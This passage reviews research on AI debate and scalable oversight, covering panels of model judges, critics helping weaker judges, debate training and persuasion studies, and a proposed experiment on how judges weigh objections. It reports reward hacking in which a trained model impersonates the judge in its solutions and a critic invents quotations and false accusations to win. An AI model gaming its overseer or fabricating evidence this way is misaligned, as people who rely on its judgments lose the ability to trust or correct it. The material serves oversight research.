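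The evidence for conformity is stronger. In panels of three copies, 25 per cent of minority judges changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8 per cent of majority judges. The minority figure rose to 54 per cent when the panel had to reach a consensus. Discussion improved accuracy only in the varied panels of seven, from 58 to 64 per cent. A panel of copies that agrees after discussion is therefore much weaker evidence than the same number of independent verdicts.

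### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested consultancy more fairly. One model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution, and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the judge could see each problem in full.

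Elasky and colleagues scored judges with a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with consultancy, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of debater and judge models, though one of these gains fell to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Debate made no clear difference for the other two pairs. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting many more right ones.

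The pairs that benefited were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection by working through the problem. The other judges treated the objection as testimony and merely summarised it. One of these judges did its own checking in 82 per cent of the consultancy verdicts the researchers reviewed, but in only 31 per cent of the debate verdicts.

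The experiment cannot show which condition matters more, because it has only five pairs and both conditions fail in the same two. There is some separate evidence about the critic's advantage. When the researchers replaced one judge with a model as strong as the debaters, the benefit of debate shrank from 14 points to 3, because the new judge was already good at spotting wrong solutions.

In the pairs where debate helped, further rounds of argument made almost no difference. Judges who saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases. One good objection was enough for these judges, probably because they could check it themselves, for example by working through an input on which the critic said the program would fail. Irving and colleagues had expected judges to learn most from whether an objection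 survives the best reply.

### How debaters learn to exploit the judge

The debaters in these experiments had not been trained to persuade a particular judge. Training adds the risk of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, called Alice, to write solutions that the judge, a weaker Gemini model, would accept as correct. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and Alice's reward was the share of votes that accepted it.

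Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy rose briefly and then fell. She learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. These comments appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. During training, the judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

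In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, Bob, who earned whatever share of the votes Alice lost. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without him, and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap. Staying near the peak matters more than the higher peak itself, because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

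Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early tests without a word limit, the judge favoured longer critiques, so Bob's grew until he won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it can stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem, often in bold or capital letters, which easily swayed the judge. Letting Alice reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe, accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge became less reliable.

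Early in training, Bob frequently conceded that Alice was right. By the end he rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions, because he lost points for conceding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Bob at first objects to 90 per cent of wrong solutions and 30 per cent of right ones. An objection is then three times as likely if the solution is wrong as if it is right. If he later objects to 99 per cent of wrong solutions and 95 per cent of right ones, an objection is only 1.04 times as likely. A judge who had learned early on to treat any objection from Bob as a warning would need to stop doing so and consider only the content of his objections.

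The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same problem without training, by generating 50 solutions to each task and picking the ones a judge liked best. On programming tasks, picking more selectively made the chosen solutions less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this effect, but also selecting the critiques that most reduced the proposer's chances made no clear difference. The main experiment covered only 28 questions. The group also noticed that critics who could not reason privately often raised several false objections before finding a real one, and by then the judge was likely to distrust them.

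### Arguments from a better persuader than any human

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation with a debater or an AI system arguing for it. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win cash prizes. They raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated subject did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

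The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the human debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, their checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and they did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was barely related to the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

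If inaccurate claims persuade as well as accurate ones, a judge learns very little from being convinced by an AI that is free to make things up. Costello and colleagues found that a chatbot free to lie could promote conspiracy theories about as well as it could refute them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this directly, since policy proposals are not simply true or false.

Participants in the policy conversations also had no opponent to point out false claims, while an AI debate provides one who is just as fast and fluent. That probably explains some of the difference between the ratios of about 3 for debate and 1 to 1.5 for consultancy. Still, a ratio of 3 would move an undecided judge to only 75 per cent, which is not enough for a decision where mistakes do serious harm. Judges can also ask for short arguments, which remove much of the advantage of making many claims and leave fewer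 to check.

### How judges weigh a bare objection

In all of these experiments, judges read the arguments, whereas Pat had only heard of Chomsky's. None of the experiments tested how judges respond to learning only that a counterargument exists. The condition in which judges saw only the critic's opening comes closest, but the opening contained reasons. A judge who became more doubtful might have been responding to those reasons, to the fact that the critic objected, or to both.

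An experiment could separate these using questions with known answers. Judges would read a question and an AI system's answer, and say how confident they were that the answer was correct. The researchers would then tell each judge, at random, one of four things:

- nothing more
- that a critic who had been told to object did so
- that a critic who was free to agree or object chose to object
- that a critic who was free to agree or object chose to agree

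The judges would then give their confidence again, without having seen the critic's reasoning. Because the researchers would know how often the critic objects to right and wrong answers, they could calculate how much each judge's confidence should have changed. Suppose the free critic objects to 20 per cent of right answers and 70 per cent of wrong ones, and a judge starts out 60 per cent confident.

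| What the judge learns | Probability if the answer is right | Probability if it is wrong | Correct new confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critic objected, as told to | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| A free critic objected | 0.2 | 0.7 | 30% |
| A free critic agreed | 0.8 | 0.3 | 80% |

The experiment would mainly test whether judges ignore the critic who had to object. Students who heard one side of a legal case were swayed by it even though they knew there was another side, which suggests that many judges would not ignore this critic. If changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 250 judges per condition would usually be enough to detect an average difference of 5 points.

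Telling only half of the judges how often the critic objects would help explain any mistakes. If only those judges respond correctly, the mistakes come from guessing the rates badly. If neither group responds correctly, people are failing to use the rates even when they know them. The researchers could also replace the free critic partway through with one who objects to nearly everything, as Bob came to do in training, and see how long judges take to notice.

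A final step would test for double counting. All the judges who had heard that a free critic objected would now read the objection, and so would a new group who had heard nothing about it. Both groups would then know the same things, including that the critic was free to agree, so their average confidence should be the same. If the judges who heard about the objection before reading it end up less confident, they have counted it twice.
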